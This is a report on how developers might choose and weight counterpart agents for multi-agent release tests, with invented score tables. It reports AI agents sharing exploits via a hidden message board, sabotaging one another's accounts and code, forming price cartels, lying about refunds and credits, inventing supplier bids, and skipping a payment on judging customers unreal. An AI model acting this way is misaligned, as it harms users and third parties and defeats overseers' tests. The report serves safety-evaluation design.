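# Choosing and updating the counterpart agents in pre-release multi-agent tests

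## What it means to gate a release on a multi-agent score

A pre-release multi-agent test has an unreleased AI model interact with other agents and records how the model behaves. An agent here is anything that acts by itself and responds to others, such as an AI model that negotiates a price or edits shared files, or a person. Developers have mostly tested their models alone, on fixed questions and tasks. That leaves out much of what models now do, since companies run many agents side by side and let them exchange messages. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) counts three prominent safety incidents within a year in which several agents acted together.

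A developer can also make a model's release depend on the result of such a test. It then has to choose the other agents, and that choice partly determines the result, because the same model may deal fairly with people and collude with copies of itself. The agents in the test will also differ from those the model meets after release, partly because the release puts many new copies of the model into circulation.

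### Terms and formula

The *candidate model* is the model the developer is deciding whether to release; researchers call it the focal agent. A *counterpart* is any other agent or person that the candidate interacts with, in a test or after release. Counterparts can include other instances of the candidate, called *own copies*. The *reference population* is the fixed, documented set of counterparts that the developer uses in the test, and the *mix* is the share of encounters given to each type.

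Before the test, the developer has to write down which of the candidate's actions count as harm, such as leaking private data, cheating a customer or joining in something nobody authorised. The *score* is the percentage of encounters in which harm occurs, so a lower score is better. A *release gate* is a rule that blocks a release, or attaches conditions to it, until a test result meets a threshold. The simplest kind uses an *absolute threshold*, a fixed limit such as harm in at most 6% of encounters.

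If every encounter involves the candidate and exactly one counterpart, the score is a weighted average:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ

Here k is the number of counterpart types, hᵢ is the candidate's harm rate with type i, and wᵢ is the share of encounters with that type. The shares add up to 1. The developer can measure each harm rate once and then calculate the score for any mix without more tests. But while the score always lies between the lowest and highest harm rates in the reference population, changing the weights can move it anywhere in that range. If the threshold falls inside the range, whether the candidate passes depends on the mix.

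The calculation assumes that the harm rates hᵢ stay constant while the shares change. If the counterparts learn how to exploit the candidate, or the candidate retains memories between encounters, the harm rates will change too.

### An invented example

The table below gives invented figures for a candidate and its predecessor, each tested in two-agent encounters with five types of counterpart. The last type is an *exploiter*, a counterpart that the developer has trained, or found by searching, to bring out the worst result. "Own copies" means copies of the model named at the top of the column.

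| Counterpart (invented figures) | Candidate's harm rate | Predecessor's harm rate | Today's mix | Later mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own copies | 12% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Rivals' current models | 3% | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Older models | 2% | 4% | 40% | 10% |
| People | 1% | 1% | 20% | 10% |
| Trained exploiter | 30% | 35% | 0% | 0% |

The limit is 6%. With today's mix, the candidate scores 0.10 × 12 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 3.1% and passes. With the later mix, it scores 6.0 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 7.2% and fails.

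Both calculations use the same candidate with the same harm rates. Its own copies went from a tenth of its encounters to half, which added 4.8 points to the score, while the smaller shares of older models and people subtracted only 0.7. If the other three types keep their present proportions to one another, the candidate crosses the limit when its own copies reach about 39% of its encounters. A developer that expects the model to sell well has reason to worry about reaching that share.

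### Why groups are harder

The weighted average can fail when three or more agents meet, because harm may depend on the combination of agents. Suppose the candidate meets two counterparts at a time, and harm occurs only when both are copies of the candidate. If each counterpart independently has a 10% chance of being a copy, harm occurs in 1% of encounters. If the chance is 50%, harm occurs in 25% of encounters. A fivefold increase in the share of copies therefore increases harm twenty-five-fold, which could not be predicted from a table of two-agent harm rates.

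The developer can still average over groups, weighting each kind of group by how often it would occur, but it has to run the groups to learn their harm rates. Seven counterparts drawn from four types can form 120 different groups with the candidate, whereas the two-agent test needs only four harm rates.

Anderson argues that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. A group may lack a good property that all its members have, or have a dangerous capability that none of them has. His main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test, but they found one another through a hidden message board and shared exploits. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. The case supports Anderson's concern, but it is still unclear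 how much the group added to what each agent would have done alone. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, and that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and was using models with reduced refusals.

### Melting Pot: separating the world from the company

The clearest research model for a reference population predates these incidents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents tests of whether agents that have learned to get on with familiar partners can also cope with strangers. Each test, called a *scenario*, combines a substrate and a background population. The *substrate* is the physical part of the world: the map, the objects and the rules. The *background population* is every agent in that world except those under test. Researchers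 can create a new test in the same world by changing the population.

Developers may train the agents under test in the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents don't meet the background population until the test. The researchers compare this population to the held-out images used to test image classifiers. A developer that gates its own release needs to keep the same separation, which will be harder because the same company trains the candidate and owns the reference population.

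Leibo and colleagues distinguish two modes by who is in the majority. In *resident* mode, the tested agents outnumber the background agents, and the goal is usually to see whether their way of cooperating survives a few unfamiliar individuals. In *visitor* mode, the background agents are the majority, and the test is often used to see whether a newcomer can pick up and follow the existing conventions without retraining. They also add a *universalization* test, in which copies of one agent fill every place and there is no background population.

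They explain the need for this with the example of a self-driving car maker. The firm does not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' vehicles, or so popular that they soon make up most of the traffic. The share may even change from day to day, for instance when a competitor recalls its product. A model developer is in much the same position, because the candidate is mostly in the minority at launch but copies of it become common if it succeeds. A two-agent encounter has no majority, but the invented example's move from today's mix to the later one is the same shift. A universalization test would have found the 12% harm rate with the candidate's own copies.

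For a scenario with one tested agent and one background agent, the Melting Pot score reduces to the weighted average given above, with reward in place of harm. In larger scenarios, the researchers handle the problem of groups by sampling them. They fill each seat from the tested or the background population and average over the resulting games. Most of their substrates have about eight players. Agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward were often less robust with new partners than agents each trained to maximise its own. This finding bears directly on pre-release tests because good conduct with familiar partners did not reliably predict conduct with strangers.

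*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the suite from over 80 scenarios to over 250 and let players have different roles, with different observations and actions. It calls the background population a "reference set of co-players", which is close to what a release gate needs.

The Melting Pot design is worth borrowing, but its main score measures how well the tested agents do for themselves, whereas a safety gate is about what they do to others. Both papers treat effects on others as a secondary measure, and suggest checking whether the background population earns less once the tested agents arrive and whether any loss is spread evenly. The agents are also small game-playing programs, and the 2021 suite left out language altogether, so scores from these games are no evidence about how a language model behaves in a negotiation.

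### What developers gate on in late 2026

Companies that build the most capable models publish policies on when they will hold a model back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counts twelve companies with such a policy and describes the policies as protocols for evaluating models for severe risks and mitigating those risks.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a High threshold for dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a model that reaches a Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European law, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules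 after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still used the same kind of thresholds. Its preparedness part covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The findings that thezvi quotes from the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* rate each model individually. Both GPT-6.2 models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and only the larger, Astra, is High in self-improvement.

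OpenAI's latest proposal for the whole industry is similar. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company wants shared capability thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. The first threshold would give priority to monitorability, meaning how well overseers can follow what a model is doing. Perplexity is a property of one model. Monitorability could in principle extend to groups, but the proposal as reported describes tracking model behaviour and does not mention a test population.

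No framework found so far states a multi-agent threshold, but a clause-by-clause reading of every company's policy might still reveal one. The policies also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at version 3.0 in February 2026, at 3.3 by May and at 3.4 since.

A developer could add such a gate to an existing release process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) and monitors behaviour closely. During external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.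 Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Some of these reviews already depend on behaviour as well as capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September, describes a blocking alignment evaluation before internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for a check even earlier, with structured safety documentation required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A multi-agent gate at the internal stage would need a different mix of counterparts from one at the external stage, because inside the company the candidate probably works mostly with staff and its own copies. In the invented example, the candidate does worse with its own copies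 than with any other counterpart except the exploiter, so it might fail the internal review and pass the external one.

A strict gate would still be a departure from present practice. OpenAI explains in *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) that its decisions about training and deployment draw on much more than scores from fixed tests, including observations from internal use and adversarial searches for failures. A good reason for this is that the level of a test score can mislead. OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test nevertheless tended to do better in production, so the scores are of some use to a developer comparing two models, but less to one relying on a fixed threshold of 6%.

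### Multi-agent tests in system cards

A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release. The only tests of groups of agents that Anderson found in these cards were Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition between AI agents, and some basic multi-agent tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. By his description, the Opus 5 tests measure capability, so they would show what a group of agents can do but would not provide the harm rates that a gate needs. His count stops at 26 August 2026, so it does not cover later Claude cards.

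It was out of date for OpenAI eight days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on unintended communication between agents, which draws on the Hugging Face incident. One test gives the model a browsing task without internet access but with a simulated message board, already filled with messages urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI revised the set-up repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour. Both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions.

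The company also searched the models' written reasoning on hard hacking problems like those in the incident. Sol's reasoning included speculation about other agents and the chance of contacting them in 43% of a sample of runs, compared with under 4% for Astra. Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of runs.

These results are useful, but they cover at most one row of the table. The counterpart on the message board is a set of prewritten messages. It cannot answer, bargain or change its approach when the model ignores it, so the test shows how Astra reacts to text from other agents but not what would happen in an exchange. OpenAI sets no pass limit in that section and only compares Astra with Sol. It also acknowledges that none of the measurements captures how readily its agents communicate with other agents working for the same user in Codex, its coding tool, although it had noticed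 them doing so in internal testing. The counterparts in Codex would often be copies of the model itself, and the row for such copies decides the outcome in the invented example.

In a much larger test in the same card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model and flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. It warns that the result is more a signal about internal use than a direct measure of safety after external release, because the two settings differ. The same caution applies to any population of counterparts that a developer draws from its own internal use.

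The GPT-6.2 cards continue this work. OpenAI lists "unauthorized coordination" among their evaluations, defined as whether agents carry out unauthorized requests from other agents. So by December 2026 at least one developer regularly tests for a multi-agent failure and tracks it from model to model, without a published reference population or a limit that would stop a release.

### What the developer has to decide

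A company that adopted the gate in the invented example would first have to decide which AI models and versions to include. If it leaves out copies of its own model and scales up the remaining shares, the candidate scores 2.1% with today's mix and 2.4% with the later one. It passes both times, so the test misses a failure that would still occur in real use.

It would then have to weight the counterparts and say whether the weights describe the market on the day of the test or the market it expects after a successful launch. To represent people, it needs either volunteers or a *human proxy*, a program or model that stands in for a person. An error in the harm rate measured with people directly affects the score. If the true rate were 6% instead of 1%, today's score would rise by one percentage point, to 4.1%.

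The kind of threshold is a separate choice. Under an absolute threshold of 6%, the candidate passes today. A *relative threshold* would compare its score with that of another system, such as its predecessor, in the same test. Here the comparison is mixed, because the candidate does better than its predecessor with rivals' models, older models and the exploiter, the same with people, and much worse with its own copies. A *worst-case threshold* would apply only to the candidate's score with the counterpart that makes it do worst. With the exploiter included and the limit still at 6%, the candidate would fail at 30%, and its predecessor would have failed at 35%.

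Finally, the developer has to decide how long a pass remains valid. The 3.1% applies only to one reference population and one mix, and both go out of date as rivals publish new models and customers switch to the candidate. Someone has to specify in advance which changes require a new test, and which counterparts should stay the same in every edition as *anchors*, so that the new score can be compared with the old.

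## Which AI models and versions to include

A developer might include a model in the reference population because the candidate may meet it often after release, or because it may bring out harm that other counterparts do not. These reasons lead to different lists. If the developer includes only common models, the population resembles the market, with its many ordinary, well-behaved agents, but misses the rare fraudulent one. Including only dangerous models produces an average score that does not describe any market.

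The two aims also require different amounts of testing. To estimate a harm rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, a developer needs roughly 750 encounters with that type of counterpart. To discover that a counterpart brings out harm in 30% of encounters, 20 are enough, because the chance that all 20 are harmless is below 0.1%. It therefore makes sense to keep two lists, one of common counterparts to test thoroughly and average into the score, and one of many dangerous counterparts to test briefly and report separately.

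### Own copies

Copies of a popular model will often meet each other, and they are likely to make the same mistakes at the same time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments in which agents running on the same model behaved more alike than people probably would. When 30 agents began work on a shared computer game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs, and they had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that contacted the system about 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. A test with one agent would have missed most of this problem, because a single program sending frequent requests does little damage.

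In Anthropic's most detailed experiment, three instances of the same model had conflicting orders to rewrite a Python program, each in a different language. The program was on a machine that all three could access, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model. With every model they tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' programs, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work.

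The outcome of the conflict depended on the version. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, which required all three agents to agree to a resolution. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended when one agent locked the others out or never settled.

The 98% is less reassuring for a release gate than it sounds, because in some runs Mythos 5 agents first ended the conflict by force and only later reversed what they had done. Mythos 5 would probably do far worse under a gate that treats any sabotage as harm than under one based only on the ending. In several episodes that ended in a truce, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task they had been instructed to do. The developer has to decide in advance whether that is a good compromise or a failure to serve the user.

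Copies of a model can also do harm by cooperating when they are meant to compete. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers in a pricing game, with identical wholesale costs and each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. A developer therefore can't assume that copies will act independently just because they have no obvious way to communicate. OpenAI learned something similar from the Hugging Face attack, in which supposedly isolated agents found one another.

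Anthropic's experiments may overstate how alike copies of a model will be in ordinary use. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and presumably "won't all be Claudes". But it still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. A developer can keep copies in the test and vary their users, memories and instructions.

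Developers also have to choose how many copies of a model to run together. Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game and measured what fraction of their proposed code changes made it into the shared program. As the groups grew from 10 agents to 80, this fraction fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It measures competence, not harm, but the result shows that a small group can be a poor guide to how a large one performs.

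### One operator or several

The row for own copies in the invented example doesn't distinguish copies run by one operator from copies run by several, and the difference is important. An *operator* is the person or company that sets an agent to work and gives it instructions. When one operator runs all the copies, they usually share a goal, and the operator can in principle read their messages and stop them all. The operator wants these copies to work together, so the main danger is what they do to outsiders or without the operator's knowledge.

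Copies of the same model that work for different operators have obligations to different customers. If two copies agree on a price, that may be sensible planning when they work for the same shop but price-fixing when they work for competing shops. The same behavior can therefore cause harm in only one of these settings. When the copies work for different operators, there may be nobody who can see both sides of the exchange, and no single operator can stop it.

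Suppose the candidate's 12% harm rate with its own copies is the average of two equally common kinds of encounter, with a rate of 4% when the copies share an operator and 20% when they don't (these figures are also invented). If three-quarters of the encounters between copies later involve different operators, the average rises to 16%. When half of all encounters are with its own copies, as in the later mix, this change alone raises the candidate's score from 7.2% to 9.2%.

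An agent's operator may also be different from the company that made its model. One business may run a team of agents that use three vendors' models, and thousands of businesses may run the same model against one another. The documentation for a reference population should therefore list each agent's model and whose interests the agent serves.

### Rivals' current models

Tests that pair the candidate with copies of itself cannot show how it will behave when its counterparts have different habits. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the company Emergence AI, is the most direct attempt to measure this. The researchers built a simulated town in which language-model agents talk, trade, vote on laws and manage their own energy supply. An agent dies if its energy runs out or if the others vote to remove it. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception, but the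 agents have tools for punching, stealing and burning down buildings.

The researchers ran five worlds for 15 days, each with ten agents in the same ten roles. Four worlds each used a different model throughout. The fifth mixed all four models, and only three of its ten agents survived. The table shows how each model fared in its own world and what share of its agents' actions broke the rules there and in the mixed world. The rule-breaking figures include only punches, thefts and arson.

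| Model | Survivors in its own world | Violations in its own world | Violations in the mixed world | Agents in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2 |

Agents fared differently in the mixed world than in the single-model worlds. If each had fared as its model did among its own copies, the two Claude agents and the three Gemini agents would have been the only survivors. Rates of rule-breaking also changed, most of all for Grok, whose rate fell to about a tenth of its single-model level. Akkil and colleagues call such changes "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. If that is right, a developer can't use tests with copies of the candidate to work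 out its harm rate among rival models.

The models also held different roles in the mixed world, which weakens this conclusion. The paper's list of agents shows that the three Grok agents there were a scientist, a designer of new capabilities and an intelligence specialist, whereas the 4.6% rate from the all-Grok world averages over all ten roles. Roles seem to matter a lot, since the Gemini agent in charge of resource strategy broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions and the one acting as conflict mediator did so in only 0.6%. Some of Grok's improvement may come from the roles it had. The all-Grok world also died out within four days, so its rate covers a much shorter period.

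The evidence that well-behaved agents began to misbehave is even weaker, consisting of three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one of the two Claude agents. The Claude agents' record on deception was better in the mixed world, where the researchers confirmed no cases. In the all-Claude world, they checked the agents' claims against the credit records and confirmed 18 cases in which an agent falsely claimed to be short of credits to get some from others. The all-Claude world therefore had the least violence and theft but the worst record on honesty, and a gate that counted only violence and theft would have missed the deception.

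There are other reasons not to apply these figures to a real release. Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and found the same broad pattern, but the published numbers come from one representative run per world. They used small, cheap models and say that the vendors' flagship models might behave differently. Their instructions encouraged conflict by telling the conflict mediator to create it and listing punching among the ways to gain influence. Emergence AI was also testing its own platform.

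The experiment still supports including rival models, because it gives a plausible case in which single-model tests would mislead. It also suggests a better design, in which the developer keeps the candidate's role, tools and instructions fixed and changes only the counterparts, much as Melting Pot keeps the substrate and swaps the background population. Any change in the harm rate is then much easier to attribute to the counterparts.

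### What a change of rivals reveals

Vending-Bench Arena comes closer to this design, and its line-ups have changed several times. It builds on a single-agent test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers and refunds (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). The agent's score is the money it has at the end. The Arena adds competition by giving each agent its own machine and letting the agents undercut one another or strike deals, as Petersson (2026), a co-founder of the testing company Andon Labs, describes in the talk *Vending-Bench*.

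Nobody tells the agents to collude. They have an incentive to win by almost any means because their instructions include a threat to shut down agents that underperform, according to *Andon Labs*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In the July line-up, the agents wrote to one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), so they could not simply look up which model they were dealing with.

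The first line-up in the table below comes from a retelling by Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models. The next two come from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The last comes from TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, which relayed a TechCrunch report on the number of broken agreements.

| Line-up | What happened |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 against three rivals, including Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro (February 2026) | Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel with all three rivals |
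| Opus 4.8 against Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | Opus 4.8 earned less than both |
| Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (June 2026) | Fable 5 earned least; it alone proposed cartels, Opus 4.8 accepted and GPT-5.5 never did |
| Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Opus 5 earned most; the models coordinated prices, then broke agreements 11, 2 and 1 times respectively |

The June line-up is the most useful for choosing counterparts, because it included a model that proposed cartels, which revealed that Opus 4.8 would accept such proposals. If Opus 4.8 had been the candidate and its developer had tested it only with GPT-5.5, the June runs suggest that neither model would have proposed a cartel, and the test would have missed Opus 4.8's willingness to join one.

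A developer could have made the opposite mistake if Fable 5 had been the candidate and GPT-5.5 its only counterpart. No cartel would have formed, because GPT-5.5 never accepted, and a developer that counted only completed cartels would have recorded no harm even though Fable 5 kept trying to form one. The developer should therefore record the candidate's attempts as well as their outcomes, and the reference population should include models that propose misconduct, models that go along with it and models that refuse.

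The release gate counts only what the candidate does, so the developer is not held responsible for its rivals' behaviour. A rival model that proposes a cartel is part of the test situation, like a customer who asks for something illegal, and the candidate can decline.

Some of the evidence from the Arena is limited. The June result is based on only five runs. Andon Labs reports that in other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which may explain part of the gap. But the share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice as high.

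A larger worry is that the models often realise they are in a simulation. In one case, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were not real. Petersson says this makes it hard to know whether a test shows how a model would treat real people. Andon Labs is trying to reduce the problem by copying a real business, with all its records, and continuing the copy as a simulation. In these simulations, it has seen fewer signs that the models notice, especially in the first few turns.

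### Older versions still in use

Some customers keep using older models after a new one comes out. In the invented example, older models make up 40% of today's encounters, more than any other type. The candidate does well with them as a group, but the versions may differ from one another, so combining them in a single row or testing only one could hide a problem.

The Claude models show why this is risky. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and Andon Labs found no case of the other two behaviours. Fable 5, which followed within two weeks, partly returned to the earlier behaviour. It planned to make a competitor dependent on it and lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer.

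Opus 5 then earned a record average of $11,182, but it invented supplier bids along the way, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). TechFeed adds that it broke an agreement with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week. Five days before Andon Labs published these results, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Anthropic used different tests, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. But anyone who chose Opus 5 as a counterpart because of Anthropic's figures would have expected it to be unusually honest.

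Opus 4.8 behaved better than the versions just before and after it, so conduct did not improve steadily from version to version. A developer who tested with only the oldest and newest versions and assumed that the rest fell in between would have been wrong.

One reason for such jumps is that developers change how they train a model between versions. Petersson relays Anthropic's account that it dropped part of the training for Opus 4.8 after finding that this part had contributed to misbehaviour. The dropped part was meant to teach business skills and reportedly also covered how to stand up to adversarial agents. *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a commentary on the model, likewise describes the removal as being for the sake of honesty. The explanation fits the change in conduct, although nobody seems to have isolated the effect by training two otherwise identical models.

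Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 but also easier to cheat, possibly as a result. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a worthless membership upgrade. A developer who counts only the harm the candidate does to others would record an improvement and overlook the losses of the candidate's own users.

A developer with a limited budget can reasonably leave out old versions that have few users and are being phased out. Other old versions may still be worth including, because a candidate that relies on its counterparts to accept a truce might do much worse with them than with its own copies. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, every episode used three copies of the same version. Mythos 5 made peace with other copies of itself, but nobody has reported what happens when one of the others is Sonnet 4.6 and keeps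 escalating.

A developer could include the most widely used old version from each large vendor, plus any other version known to behave very differently. It can choose among its own models better than outsiders can, because it knows when it changed the training. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 would be a good pair for Anthropic, since one negotiates better and the other is more honest.

### Open-weight and fine-tuned models

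The makers of an *open-weight* model publish its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it and change it. People often change it by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A business might fine-tune a model to make it better at selling insurance, and a criminal might do so to stop it from refusing harmful requests.

Open-weight models compete seriously with closed ones. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, took part in the July Arena, and Petersson ranks GLM-5.2, from another Chinese family, second on the single-agent benchmark, ahead of GPT-5.5. A reference population with models from only a few large American companies would leave out agents that the candidate is likely to meet, and most of the agents whose behaviour the original maker no longer controls.

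Thousands of people can each produce a different version of the same model, and the developer will never hear about most of them, so no sample can represent them all. The developer can still learn something useful by taking one or two popular open-weight families and testing the candidate with three versions of each: the published form, one tuned hard for commercial success, and one with its refusals removed. The published form is included to represent the market, and the altered versions mostly to cover dangers. If the candidate behaves the same way with all three, testing further variants is less urgent.

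Open-weight models also make good anchors for later editions of the reference population, because the developer can run them on its own computers and keep an exact copy for as long as it likes. Akkil and colleagues warn that anyone who wants to repeat their experiment depends on the vendors to keep the same versions available, a problem that a stored copy of an open-weight model avoids.

Fine-tuning is only one way to change an agent, and often not the easiest. The Gemini agents in *Emergence World* had the same parameters but different roles, and their rates of rule-breaking differed more than tenfold. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 ran its business much better at the "High" reasoning setting than at "Max", perhaps because it filled its memory less quickly. For each agent in a reference population, the developer should therefore record the instructions, tools, memory and reasoning setting,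 because another team could not reproduce the counterpart from a name such as "Opus 4.8" alone.

### Careless and hostile agents

Some agents will do damage because their operators set them up badly, and others because their operators want them to. The candidate may rarely meet either kind, but a dishonest operator can choose its victims, and the harm from a single bad encounter may outweigh the benefits of many good ones.

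A test from Anthropic shows how a developer can include a hostile agent with few resources. The model makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, without seeing the facts itself. Four scripted "scouts" send it reports, each covering part of the situation, and one scout lies at a fixed rate. The reports overlap, so the model can identify the liar from contradictions, but the researchers don't warn it that a source might be unreliable. They compare its decisions with those of a simple rule that treats every report as true and those of an ideal player that works out who lies.

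As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Beyond a pass or fail, this shows a developer how much dishonesty a candidate tolerates before its decisions suffer. The scripted liar also behaves identically in every test, so changes in its behavior can't explain a difference between two candidates.

But a script cannot learn. If the candidate becomes suspicious, the script will not switch to another story, as a real fraudster would. OpenAI's message-board test has the same weakness. Scripts are good for testing common, well-understood attacks, but a developer that wants to know the worst case also needs a trained exploiter.

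One objection to hostile agents is that a tester can invent any number of them and, by trying hard enough, make any model look bad. This is a good reason to keep them out of the average unless there is evidence of how often they occur. In the invented example, giving the exploiter 5% of encounters and shrinking the other shares in proportion would raise today's score from 3.1% to 4.4%, but that rise would depend entirely on a guess about how common exploiters are. Testers can report the 30% harm rate separately without making that guess.

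A population with too many liars can also mislead developers, who may adjust a model to resist every deceiver until it trusts nobody. Anthropic ran a second experiment in which agents that trust nobody do badly. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four agents had pointed to the wrong choice. The decisive facts were spread among individual agents, who had to share them and be believed. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, even though a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

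Anthropic concludes that simply making models more sceptical or more trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other. The reference population should therefore include honest agents that report surprising information as well as dishonest ones. Otherwise a candidate model could pass by ignoring every other agent, and its users would lose useful information from those agents.

Tests should also include careless agents, which are more common than malicious ones. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue, for example, were not trying to cause harm. A developer can imitate such agents by giving an ordinary model vague instructions, too many permissions or an outdated record of what has already happened. The developer can then check whether the candidate makes matters worse, for example by retaliating or by copying the careless behaviour because every other agent is doing it.

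### Which models a developer can get

The developer can only test the candidate with models it can obtain. The next releases from rivals are the hardest to obtain because competitors keep them secret, but they may reach the market at about the same time as the candidate.

Andon Labs published its results for Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and those for Fable 5 on 9 June. A rival company that tested its own candidate in the last days of May would have used Opus 4.8 as the latest Claude model. Less than two weeks later, its product could have been competing with a Claude model that proposed cartels much more readily. The company could not have prevented this by choosing more carefully among the models available at the time.

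Released models pose smaller problems. If a rival offers its model only as an online service, every message the candidate sends in the test passes through the rival's computers, so the rival could in principle learn how an unreleased product negotiates or which tasks it is good at. The rival can also change the model or its filters during the test without telling anyone. A developer can use disguised accounts or ask a third party to run the test, but it still can't keep the counterpart fixed the way it can with an open-weight model.

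Joint tests would be the most direct remedy. Two companies could each give an unreleased model to an independent tester, which would run the models together and tell each company only how its own model behaved. Andon Labs already does part of this. It has tested several Claude models as an outside evaluator, and it regularly puts them in the same market as models from OpenAI and others. However, no two competitors have yet both handed over models that they have not announced.

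Commercial secrecy makes joint tests of unreleased models difficult. Taking part would reveal that a company has a model nearly ready, and perhaps how capable it is. Even private results could help a competitor by showing that its model can exploit the other company's. The companies would also have to finish their models at roughly the same time, or one would have to wait. A developer is most likely to want a joint test shortly before a release, when a leak or delay would hurt it most.

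Until such tests exist, a developer can prepare for an unknown rival by varying how the models it already has behave. It might include both the best-behaved and the worst-behaved recent model from each vendor, because the next one could resemble either. It can also instruct a strong model of its own to bargain aggressively, propose illegal deals or refuse all cooperation. These substitutes give little evidence of how often the candidate will meet such behaviour, so their results belong with the dangerous cases and not in the average.

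## How to weight and sample the counterparts

After choosing the counterparts, a developer has to decide how much weight to give each type. It can weight all types equally, weight each by its expected share of real encounters, or calculate the weights from the test results. The table shows the first two approaches for the invented example, without the exploiter and with the same 6% limit.

| Weighting (invented figures) | Own copies | Rivals' models | Older models | People | Candidate's score |
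|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.5% |
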